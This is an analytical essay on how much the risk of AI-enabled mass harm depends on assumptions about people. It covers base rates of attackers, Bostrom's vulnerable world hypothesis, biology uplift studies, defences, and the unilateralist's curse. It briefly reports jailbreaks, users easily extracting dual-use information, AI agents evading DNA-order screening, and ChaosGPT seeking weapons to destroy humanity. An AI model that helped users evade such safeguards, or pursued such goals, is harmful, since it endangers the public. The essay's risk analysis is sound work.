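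Pilots are a smaller group whose members all control a machine that can kill others. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* attributes six of 1,292 fatal US aircraft accidents in the five years before that crash to pilot suicide, and three of 454 in the two years after.

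Those figures are shares of accidents, not rates per pilot. The United States has about 600,000 pilots, so nine suicides in seven years, or 4.2 million pilot-years, is about two per million pilots per year. With so few events, the 95% range is about one to four per million. The true number of suicides may also be higher than nine. Six of the nine pilots had told somebody they intended to kill themselves, and investigators could easily mistake the suicide of a pilot who told nobody for an accident.

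This rate happens to be close to Sotos's p, but it measures something else. Only one passenger died in the nine crashes, and the investigators did not report the passenger's relationship to the pilot. If the pilot meant to kill the passenger, that is one such killing in 4.2 million pilot-years, with a 95% range from one in 170 million to one in 750,000. Many private pilots fly alone or with a few people they know, so the data reveal little about willingness to kill strangers in large numbers. They suggest most people ready to die in a plane do not try to take others with them.

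A rate estimated from one period may not hold in the next. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* found four suicide crashes in the United States in the first year after the September 11, 2001, attacks, three in the second and one in the third. Only the first year's increase was statistically significant.

### What people have asked AI to do

In April 2023 someone gave ChaosGPT, an early AI agent, the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. It ran on Auto-GPT, free software that let a language model break a goal into steps and search the web. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that the agent searched for the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device. It also tried to recruit a second AI agent, which would not help,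 and posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers.

This shows that at least one person will type the instruction when they lose nothing by it and it is almost certain to fail. The user posted a video of the attempt, which suggests a stunt, and nobody knows whether the same person would have given the instruction to a system able to carry it out. The attempt is poor evidence about the apocalyptic residual, which includes only people who would accept a great personal loss. It is better evidence for a different weak assumption, that somebody will give a dangerous order as a joke or out of curiosity.

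Attackers who consult chatbots have shown more serious intent. The school shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months, according to a *Mother Jones* investigation described in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026). *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (AP, 2026) mentions links between AI chats and a mass shooting in Canada, as well as suicides in Florida and Texas. The suicides should be counted separately, for the same reason as most of the pilots.

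The widest count comes from *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research centre in The Hague. It identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI between the start of 2025 and October 2026. Europe, the United States and Canada have about 1.1 billion inhabitants, so this is roughly one known plot a year for every 190 million people. The true number must be at least as high, because the police do not discover every plot or always learn which tools the plotters used. However, the count also depends on how widely people use chatbots in general. A plotter who asks a chatbot for help in 2026 might have used a search engine in 2016, so a rising count need not mean that more people want to kill.

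Interviews can reveal intentions that never became plots. dexteringram's newsletter article *The handler was the app* reports that the researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and a rival faction. Their groups used AI for conventional fighting, including advice on jumping trenches by motorcycle. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, some of them said that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. This is direct evidence that an organized group had at least thought about killing on a larger scale, but it doesn't show how common such thinking was in the group, let alone among the public, because Juelich interviewed only former members who were willing to talk.

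AI companies can see conversations that the police and researchers cannot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. One involved a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. Two others involved venoms and toxins that might become either medicines or weapons. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company interprets the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are evading its access controls, not that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent.

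Dividing the five cases by the number of Claude users would not give a reliable estimate of p. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and it says they are not typical. It also acknowledges that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work that could serve either medicine or weapons. Counting the people involved is difficult too. The orthopoxvirus account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, while a single app studio used many throwaway accounts to run fake dating apps. Someone planning a massacre also has reason to avoid monitored services and use a model that runs on a private computer, where no company would count the attempt.

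### What an empty record can show

Nobody has yet ended civilization with a pathogen, and nobody is known to have deliberately caused a large epidemic with an engineered one. A simple rule turns an empty record like this into an upper limit on the rate. If n person-years have passed and the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no event is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives

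r ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of leaving the record empty, which is why statisticians call it a 95% upper limit.

Sotos used a count of 180,000 authors to estimate how many people could end civilization. Over 20 years they make 3.6 million person-years, so the limit is about 8 in 10 million a year, slightly below his p of one in a million. This would suggest that his p is too high only if all 180,000 could have ended civilization throughout those 20 years, because the peaceful years of someone who could not have done it add nothing to n.

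*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* counts a person as able only if they can make or obtain the weapon and deliver it in quantities that bring civilization down. The paper says the number of people actually engineering artificial organisms is certainly far smaller than the number of authors it counts. The next table shows how much the limit depends on who was able.

| People assumed able | Harm that has not happened | Person-years | 95% upper limit per person per year |
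|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 authors for 20 years | End of civilization | 3.6 million | 8 in 10 million |
| 1% of those authors for 20 years | End of civilization | 36,000 | 83 in a million |
| Righetti's 22,000 able biologists for 20 years | Deliberate epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths | 440,000 | 7 in a million |
| The leaders of the United States and Russia for 60 years | Civilization-ending nuclear war | 120 | 2.5 in 100 |

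If nobody has ever been able to end civilization with a pathogen, n is zero, and the lack of such an epidemic so far sets no upper limit on how often people would try. Righetti's central estimate of how often biologists try is 0.3 in a million a year, with a 90% range that goes up to 3 in a million. The limit in the third row, 7 in a million, is more than twice the top of that range, so 20 years without such an epidemic would not rule out any part of it.

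These are limits on how many people both try and succeed. If failed releases go unnoticed, the limit on releases in the third row is five times as high, about 34 in a million, using Righetti's 20% chance that a released virus starts an epidemic.

Nobody would be left to record a civilization-ending attack, so direct evidence of one is impossible by definition, as Kallenborn and Ackerman point out. Suppose 180,000 people really could carry out such an attack, and the true rate at which they did so was one in 100,000 a year. About 36 of them would be expected to act within 20 years, and a civilization would almost never survive. If one did, its statisticians would find no attacks on record and calculate the same upper limit of 8 in 10 million, which would be twelve times too low. The rule normally gives a false limit at most 5% of the time, but it would always give one to civilizations that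 survived such a high rate.

This problem is much smaller for disasters that leave most people alive. If somebody had caused an epidemic that killed 10,000 people, plenty of others would be alive to count it. An estimate should therefore start from smaller and failed attacks, then add a separate judgement about how often such attacks would grow into a catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that failures are a biased sample, since a successful attacker might have little in common with those who failed.

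### How rare such people might be

A sceptic can accept that these people exist and still think one in a million is far too high. Ending the world is an odd aim for anyone with a political cause, and the two known groups that came closest both planned for survivors. Kallenborn and Ackerman rate the chance of terrorists destroying humanity as extremely low in the near to medium term. They add that an attack on that scale is currently much harder for one person than for a group, and that in most cases every member of the group would have to share the motive. Family loyalty, romance and thrill-seeking draw people into ordinary terrorism, but they are unlikely to make anyone accept the death of the world. The shared motive would therefore probably have to be ideological, and few ideologies call for destroying humanity.

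The two researchers also give the best-known reply. They think it almost certain that among 8 billion people, with their varied illnesses, traumas and beliefs, at least a handful will decide to exterminate humanity. This is a persuasive argument that such people exist, but it supports a much smaller share of people than the misuse argument often assumes. A handful out of 8 billion is about one in a billion, whereas one in a million would be 8,000 people. If a million people drawn at random from the world had the ability to exterminate humanity, and one person in a billion were willing, the chance that any of them was willing would be about 0.1%.

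Defenders of the misuse argument can make a stronger case from what the sceptic's evidence leaves out. Known cases come from a time when hardly anyone had the means, so they show only the minimum number of people with the motive. The need for accomplices who share the motive protects the world only while one person cannot do the work alone, and an AI system that could replace skilled accomplices would remove that protection. Most versions of the argument also need only someone willing to kill thousands, and the evidence that such people exist is much better. Aum Shinrikyo, the Columbine attackers and the Germanwings co-pilot all tried to kill large numbers of people they did not know well or at all.

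How much this helps the argument depends on N, the number of people able to carry out an attack. If they decided to attack at the rate of US public mass shooters, one in 80 million a year, an N of one million would give about a 1% chance of an attempt in a year and 12% over ten years. With an N of 100 million, the yearly chance would be 71%. Fewer people may choose pathogens than guns, for the reasons Amodei lists, or pathogens may attract people who want more deaths than a gun can cause. A defender who adopts this more cautious rate cannot rely on a few thousand trained biologists and must argue that AI will make the ability very common.

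## From a willing person to a catastrophe

A person who wants to kill millions needs a weapon that is powerful enough, obtainable and hard to stop. The misuse argument therefore depends mostly on premises about technology and defence. Its best-known version, in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), assumes very little about people.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

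Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines Szilard discovering that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could close every physics department, but students barred from the subject would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Nobody could remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Eventually, nihilists, extortionists and curious people would destroy many cities. Bostrom regards it as luck that real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce.

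The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably detect and stop individuals or small groups who break the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
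- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody has good grounds for being confident that it is false.

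The misuse argument corresponds to what Nick Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is "so destructive and so easy to use" that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.

### The premise about technology

Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other in this definition. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. He then keeps the people the same but changes the weapon, so that a similar team could spend a year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. He expects civilization in this second world to fall within a few years.

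The easy nukes scenario requires more willing people than the pathogen scenario, because hundreds of them must each destroy a city. Bostrom thinks this almost follows from the law of large numbers, if any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to do it. If everyone could build a bomb and one person in a million wanted to use it, there would be 8,000 bombers. At one in a billion there would be only eight, who could cause horrific losses but kill nowhere near 15% of humanity. With the pathogen, one of those eight would be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat can deter, but the record of past attacks does not establish that figure.

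A critic can accept everything Bostrom assumes about people and still reject the premise about technology. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes a rough opposite of Bostrom's view, the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition.

Nielsen also gives a reason it is hard to know which kind of world we live in. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants would never see a fire, since carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. Yet a chemist who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the sand, and the burning metal would release more oxygen from the air. The fire could spread across the planet, but the idea would seem absurd to the inhabitants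 until they understood a great deal of chemistry. The story makes it harder to rule out a black ball on Earth, but it is not evidence that one exists.

Nielsen once thought the laws of physics and the level of technology decided whether such recipes for ruin exist. He now thinks contingent facts also matter, such as which pathogens people's immune systems can already fight. Building defences can therefore make a world less vulnerable even if dangerous discoveries remain known.

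### The chain from wish to harm

A weapon could still be hard to use even if AI made it easier. To cause a catastrophe with AI's help, someone must be willing to do it, have access to a capable system, persist through months of work, get past the system's safeguards, complete the physical work and release something that defences fail to contain. The table uses invented numbers to show how these conditions combine.

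| Link | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Have access to a capable AI system | | 1 billion |
| Are willing to cause a catastrophe | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| Persist | 10% | 100 |
| Get past the safeguards | 5% | 5 |
| Complete the physical work | 1% | 0.05 |
| Defeat society's defences | 100% | 0.05 |

If people's attempts are independent, an expected 0.05 successes means about a 5% chance of at least one success. The next table changes one link at a time.

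| Change to the example | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 5% |
| One in 100 million is willing | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| Half of the willing persist | 0.25 | 22% |
| The safeguards stop nobody | 1 | 63% |
| 10% complete the physical work | 0.5 | 39% |
| Defences contain nine in ten releases | 0.005 | 0.5% |

The links multiply, so a tenfold change in any of them changes the expected number of successes tenfold. Someone who thinks willing people are ten times rarer will get the same result as before if they also think those people are ten times as likely to complete the physical work. The chance of persisting can rise at most tenfold, from 10% to 100%, while the chance of completing the physical work can rise a hundredfold. If AI removed every obstacle after willingness, all 1,000 willing people would succeed.

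Each percentage applies only to the people who reach that link, and they may be unusual. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 willing people are trained biologists. Half of them persist, a fifth of those get past the safeguards, and a fifth of those complete the work. The ten would add 0.2 expected successes, about four times as many as the other 990 together. Applying the beginners' success rate to everyone would therefore miss most of the danger.

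The links can also fail for everyone at once. A jailbreak, a trick that makes a model ignore its restrictions, can spread online within hours. Suppose that instead of letting 5% of people through, the safeguards have a 5% chance of letting everyone through and otherwise stop everyone. The expected number of successes is still 0.05, but the chance of at least one falls to about 3%, while the chance of two or more rises from 0.12% to 1.3%. The rise matters little if one release is enough to devastate civilization, but it matters a great deal if several are needed.

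### Are skilled people less willing?

The computer scientist Bill Joy warned in 2000 that new technologies would empower extreme individuals. Amodei builds on this warning and argues that the world has been safer than the number of people capable of mass destruction would suggest. Such destruction requires both motive and ability, and he thinks the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill but lack the skill. AI would break this correlation by giving the loner the ability of a trained virologist.

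The evidence that skilled people are less likely to attempt mass harm is mixed. Amodei names Kaczynski and Ivins as skilled exceptions but considers such people rare. He also concedes that many terrorists are "at least relatively well-educated" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Righetti's estimates instead assume that biologists try to make a virus about 30 times as often as people without a science degree.

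Skilled people can also have motives other than private malice. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The scientists with links to a state might have been doing their jobs. A state can hire people who would never attack anyone on their own initiative, so stable careers do more to prevent lone attacks than to prevent weapons programmes.

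The misuse argument holds without Amodei's correlation, which affects only how much AI adds to the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 experts each have a one-in-10-million chance a year of attacking, and AI gives the same ability to 2 million other people. If the newcomers have the same rate, the expected number of attacks rises about a hundredfold. The number rises about a thousandfold if their rate is ten times higher, as Amodei fears, and still rises elevenfold if their rate is ten times lower. The argument therefore needs only the weak assumption that the newcomers' rate is not close to zero.

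### What uplift studies have found

Experiments can partly answer whether AI gives newcomers this ability. Uplift studies give some people an AI system and others only the internet or a different system, then compare how well they do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models of mid-2025, with the filters against misuse switched off. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

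The models may still have helped. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made completing the core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. If the 1% who complete the physical work in the invented chain had only the internet, multiplying their share by 1.32 would raise the chance of a catastrophe from about 5% to 6%, and multiplying it by 2.35 would raise the chance to 11%.

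Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. A doubling falls within the range of the trial's pooled estimate, but a tripling does not. The trial also surprised specialists and people with strong forecasting records, who had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. In a commentary from METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, a researcher who worked on the trial says that it led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

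AI did much more for beginners working at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no science background, and 47 had scientific training and programming experience. They worked on eight sets of difficult problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a beginner, which suggests that many participants had not learned to use them well.

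The study is also relevant to safeguards, because 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm. In the invented chain, letting 90% of people past the safeguards instead of 5% would raise the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 59%. But these participants were answering test questions about biology, and someone who needs months of help with an attack gives a company many more chances to notice. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has used a separate filter for biological weapons since mid-2025, because every model can be jailbroken.

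Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer and much smaller trial. Reflection, an AI company, asked 20 people to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten with its own model, Beam, and ten with another model, Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. The trial also measured only how much Beam adds when people can already use Kimi K3. A series of companies could each find that their new model adds little, even if AI as a whole had made attacks much easier than they were with the internet alone.

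None of these studies establishes how much today's models help in a laboratory. The large trial used models from mid-2025, and the METR commentary notes that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The trial also tested only beginners. Helping a team of experts design something new is a separate danger, which the commentary says will probably be much harder to test in a trial.

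### The skill that nobody writes down

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, distinguishes access to information from the skill to use it. Many sceptics think skill is the real barrier. They point to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words and usually learned by doing. Even with a perfect explanation of a procedure from a model, a person may contaminate every sample. The large trial seems to support the sceptics, since participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

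However, the trial's records weaken that reading. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined one task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the physical work. The original analysis recorded 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials, but only 12 finished, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The others had often gone wrong because a model gave them bad advice.

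Twelve successes out of 29 is a rate of 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implies. If a better model had corrected the plans of all 60 people who reached this stage, and they had succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found.

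In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

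The trial only partly supports this view. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which experts had expected to be difficult, but about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. The trial also supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

The argument of Jia and colleagues also contains a tension. If basic skills were enough, many people must have been able to attack for years before AI could help them. Suppose that American universities had produced 131,500 graduates with these skills every year for 20 years, and that each could cause a large epidemic from graduation onwards. Together, they would have had this ability for about 26 million person-years. No deliberate epidemic of this kind is on record, so the 95% upper limit on the rate at which such a person tries and succeeds would be about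 one in 9 million a year.

If few people had the skill instead, the empty record is weak evidence about what people want, and AI could change more. So anyone who argues that AI greatly increases the risk has reason to agree with the sceptics that a lack of skill has been a barrier until now.

AI may eventually do some of the physical work too. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, matched or beat human experts on tests of computer-based biological work. In a real laboratory, an OpenAI model also wrote a procedure and ran it on a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), agents also beat the median expert at programming laboratory equipment and at evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. A robot's user does not need steady hands or patience, so automation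 could make the user more likely to persist with the physical work and complete it. The user must still get access to the robot, and its owner can watch what it makes.

### Attack and defence

Optimists such as LeCun reply that AI strengthens defenders too. It could speed up vaccine development, detect outbreaks earlier and find weaknesses in software before attackers do. A defence that contains 90% of releases cancels out a tenfold rise in the number of people who manage a release.

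Defence can also raise the number of successful releases needed for a catastrophe, so the argument has to assume more about what people will do. Suppose the safeguards in the invented example stop nobody, so the expected number of successful releases is one. If a single release is enough for a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe is 63%. If better hospitals and vaccines mean it takes at least three, the chance falls to 8%.

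Amodei is pessimistic about defending against biological attacks because, he argues, a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people in very little time. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks because they are much less likely to kill people and he thinks defence might keep up with them or even get ahead. An argument about misuse can therefore be much stronger for one technology than for another, even with the same attackers.

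Optimists about defence also make an assumption about human behaviour. They assume that enough governments and companies will build defences, pay for them and keep them running before an attack happens, which is a much stronger assumption than that one person will attack. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order that included the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, although methods of screening orders exist. Nielsen notes that markets supply too little safety because much of it is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. He and Bostrom want to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but Nielsen thinks that nobody has yet worked out how to make this profitable.

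### How much prevention would be enough?

The weak assumption about people that makes the misuse argument persuasive also makes the danger hard to prevent. Suppose an attack became so easy that all 1,000 willing people in the invented example would succeed if nobody stopped them. To keep the chance of even one success below 1%, prevention would have to fail in no more than about one in 100,000 attempts.

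Making people kinder would help only a little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose that 1,000 people are willing and that the number required is between one and 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the willing to 500 would prevent a catastrophe only if the technology required between 501 and 1,000 attackers, which has about a 10% chance. If the range went up to a million and a million people were willing, the chance would be about 5%. Deterrence would also do little against willing attackers.

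Bostrom concludes that a general defence against Type-1 vulnerabilities would need extremely effective preventive policing. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies the wearer's activity and alerts an officer if it looks suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone this way would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world economic output.

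Even very accurate surveillance of a large population could miss an attacker and would flag many innocent people. Suppose a system monitors a billion people, 1,000 of whom are attackers. If it catches 99.9% of attackers and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, it would miss one attacker and flag about a million innocent people. The one attacker it missed might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Surveillance also adds a new assumption about human behaviour, that the few people who run the system will not abuse it. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance may have very serious downsides, but says almost nothing about them because he thinks they are already well known.

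The economist Robin Hanson objects to this omission in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018). He argues that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should also look for new harms. He worries that extreme cases make bad law, and that it may be very hard to weigh the unlikely disasters that more government would prevent against those it would cause. He also thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites the response to fears about nanotechnology.

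Hanson also doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He had seen no data showing that guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, as people often say of technology. He quotes Sandberg, who had found no strong trend either and pointed out that heavier weapons need large support teams. This is good evidence against a steadily growing danger, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which could arrive as a single discovery after centuries without a trend. AI could also do the work of the support teams that Sandberg describes.

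Some critics attribute a stronger conclusion to Bostrom than he draws. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, stresses that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a certain kind of black ball exists, such as a pathogen that could kill billions after one malicious use. The commenter also quotes Bostrom as saying that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable. Someone who gives the hypothesis a probability of 1% therefore has far less reason to accept mass surveillance than someone who gives it 50%.

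Less drastic measures can achieve a lot if they fail independently. Four barriers that each stop 95% of attackers would together let through about six in a million, which is fewer than the one in 100,000 that the example allows. The barriers could include filters on AI models, checks on DNA orders, background checks for laboratory staff and rapid detection of outbreaks. Bostrom supports several such measures and thinks screening staff could make a real difference in the first years of a dangerous technology, when only a few specialists can use it. But barriers rarely fail independently. An attacker clever enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next, and a capable AI system without safeguards could help an attacker get past several.

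## When well-meaning people misjudge a risk

A catastrophe could also begin with someone who wants to help but misjudges the consequences. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that altruists will take harmful actions too often if any one of them can act alone and each relies on their own judgement. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

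The argument doesn't require malice, so it seems to assume even less about people than the misuse argument does. But it still depends on how people make decisions, because a group of altruists who reasoned differently would largely avoid the curse.

### How the curse works

Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the average temperature falls by almost a degree. The most optimistic of the twenty estimates has determined the outcome for everyone, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high, even when the typical estimate is about right. This is known as the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

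In the model, N agents consider an action whose true value to the world is V, whoever carries it out. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and each agent acts if their own estimate is above zero. Suppose the action is harmful, so V is negative. An agent then refrains as long as their error is no larger than −V. If F(x) is the chance that an error is at most x, the chance that all N agents refrain is F(−V)^N, and the chance that at least one acts is

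1 − F(−V)^N

This is the earlier "at least one" formula, but p is now an agent's chance of misjudging this one decision instead of the yearly rate. The errors in the table follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

| True value of the action | 1 agent | 5 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

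Bostrom and colleagues work through the case in the first row, where the harm is as large as a typical error. The other rows show that the curse is much weaker when the harm is large compared with people's errors. An altruist would have to be badly wrong to do something that kills millions of people. The argument is more plausible for actions with a small chance of disaster, because their value depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that there is little data on such risks, so people have to rely on models and reach very different views.

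The errors also have to be at least partly independent. If all twenty agents relied on the same flawed study and made exactly the same error, the chance in the first row would fall from 97% to 16%. If half the variance of each agent's error were shared, the chance would be about 65%.

The same arrangement makes it very unlikely that no one will act on a good idea. If an action has a value of +1, a single agent wrongly rejects it 16% of the time, but five agents all reject it only about once in 10,000 times.

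### Dangerous findings and model weights

In 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits there but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as a fairly clear case of the unilateralist's curse. They are less sure that the curse applies to the magazine *The Progressive*. Its staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it in 1979. Only four governments were thought to know the secret, and each had kept it, but the staff believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

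Scientists face similar choices about what to study and publish. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the unilateralist's curse explains why researchers made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in a laboratory. He worries that one scientist in 100 might pursue work that should be left alone. If each of 100 scientists independently had a 1% chance of misjudging such a project, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would pursue it. Publication is especially hard to reverse. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that a single well-meaning scientist can permanently release dangerous technical information, and recommends caution even when citing hazards that are already public.

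AI developers make a comparable decision about whether to release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), developers cannot recall released weights, users can remove the built-in safeguards, and the industry has no common standard for deciding when to release.

Developers who want the best outcome could still disagree about what to do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares four policies in a mathematical model of the benefits and harms. Under its baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give defenders access 1.72 years before everyone else. Across 2,048 other sets of assumptions, releasing the weights with safeguards is best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, keeping control of access in 18.3% and releasing the weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.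 A developer who is wrong about how quickly attackers could find a substitute might therefore release a model that should have stayed private. The unilateralist's curse applies to such decisions only to the extent that developers are trying to serve the common good, and commercial rivalry gives them other reasons to release.

### What a rational agent would infer

The formula assumes that each agent acts whenever their own estimate is favourable. Bostrom and colleagues call such agents naive, and they acknowledge that sufficiently rational agents could manage the curse even without talking to each other. A rational agent would recognise that their choice makes a difference only if everyone else refrains, which suggests that everyone else judged the action unfavourably.

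The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer used this reasoning in a 1998 analysis of juries, and it also applies to the curse. Suppose 15 scientists have each found the same dangerous result. Publishing it is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist independently forms an impression of which it is that is right 75% of the time. They consider publishing wrongly as bad as wrongly staying silent, so each wants to publish if the chance that publishing is good is above 50%.

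Now suppose that all of them publish whenever their impression is favourable. If one scientist has a favourable impression, her choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent, which means they all had unfavourable impressions. Each impression shifts the odds by a factor of three, and hers cancels one of the 14, leaving 13. The odds against publication being good are then 3^13 to one, or about 1.6 million to one, so she should stay silent despite her own impression. The others should reason in the same way, so following one's own impression is not an equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody has a reason to depart from).

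Everyone staying silent is not an equilibrium either. If the others would stay silent whatever they thought, she can learn nothing from their silence, so she should trust her own impression and publish.

The solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time. Call that probability g. If publication is good, each of the others stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75g, and if it is bad, with probability 1 − 0.25g. A scientist with a favourable impression has no reason to prefer either choice when

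0.75 × (1 − 0.75g)^14 = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25g)^14

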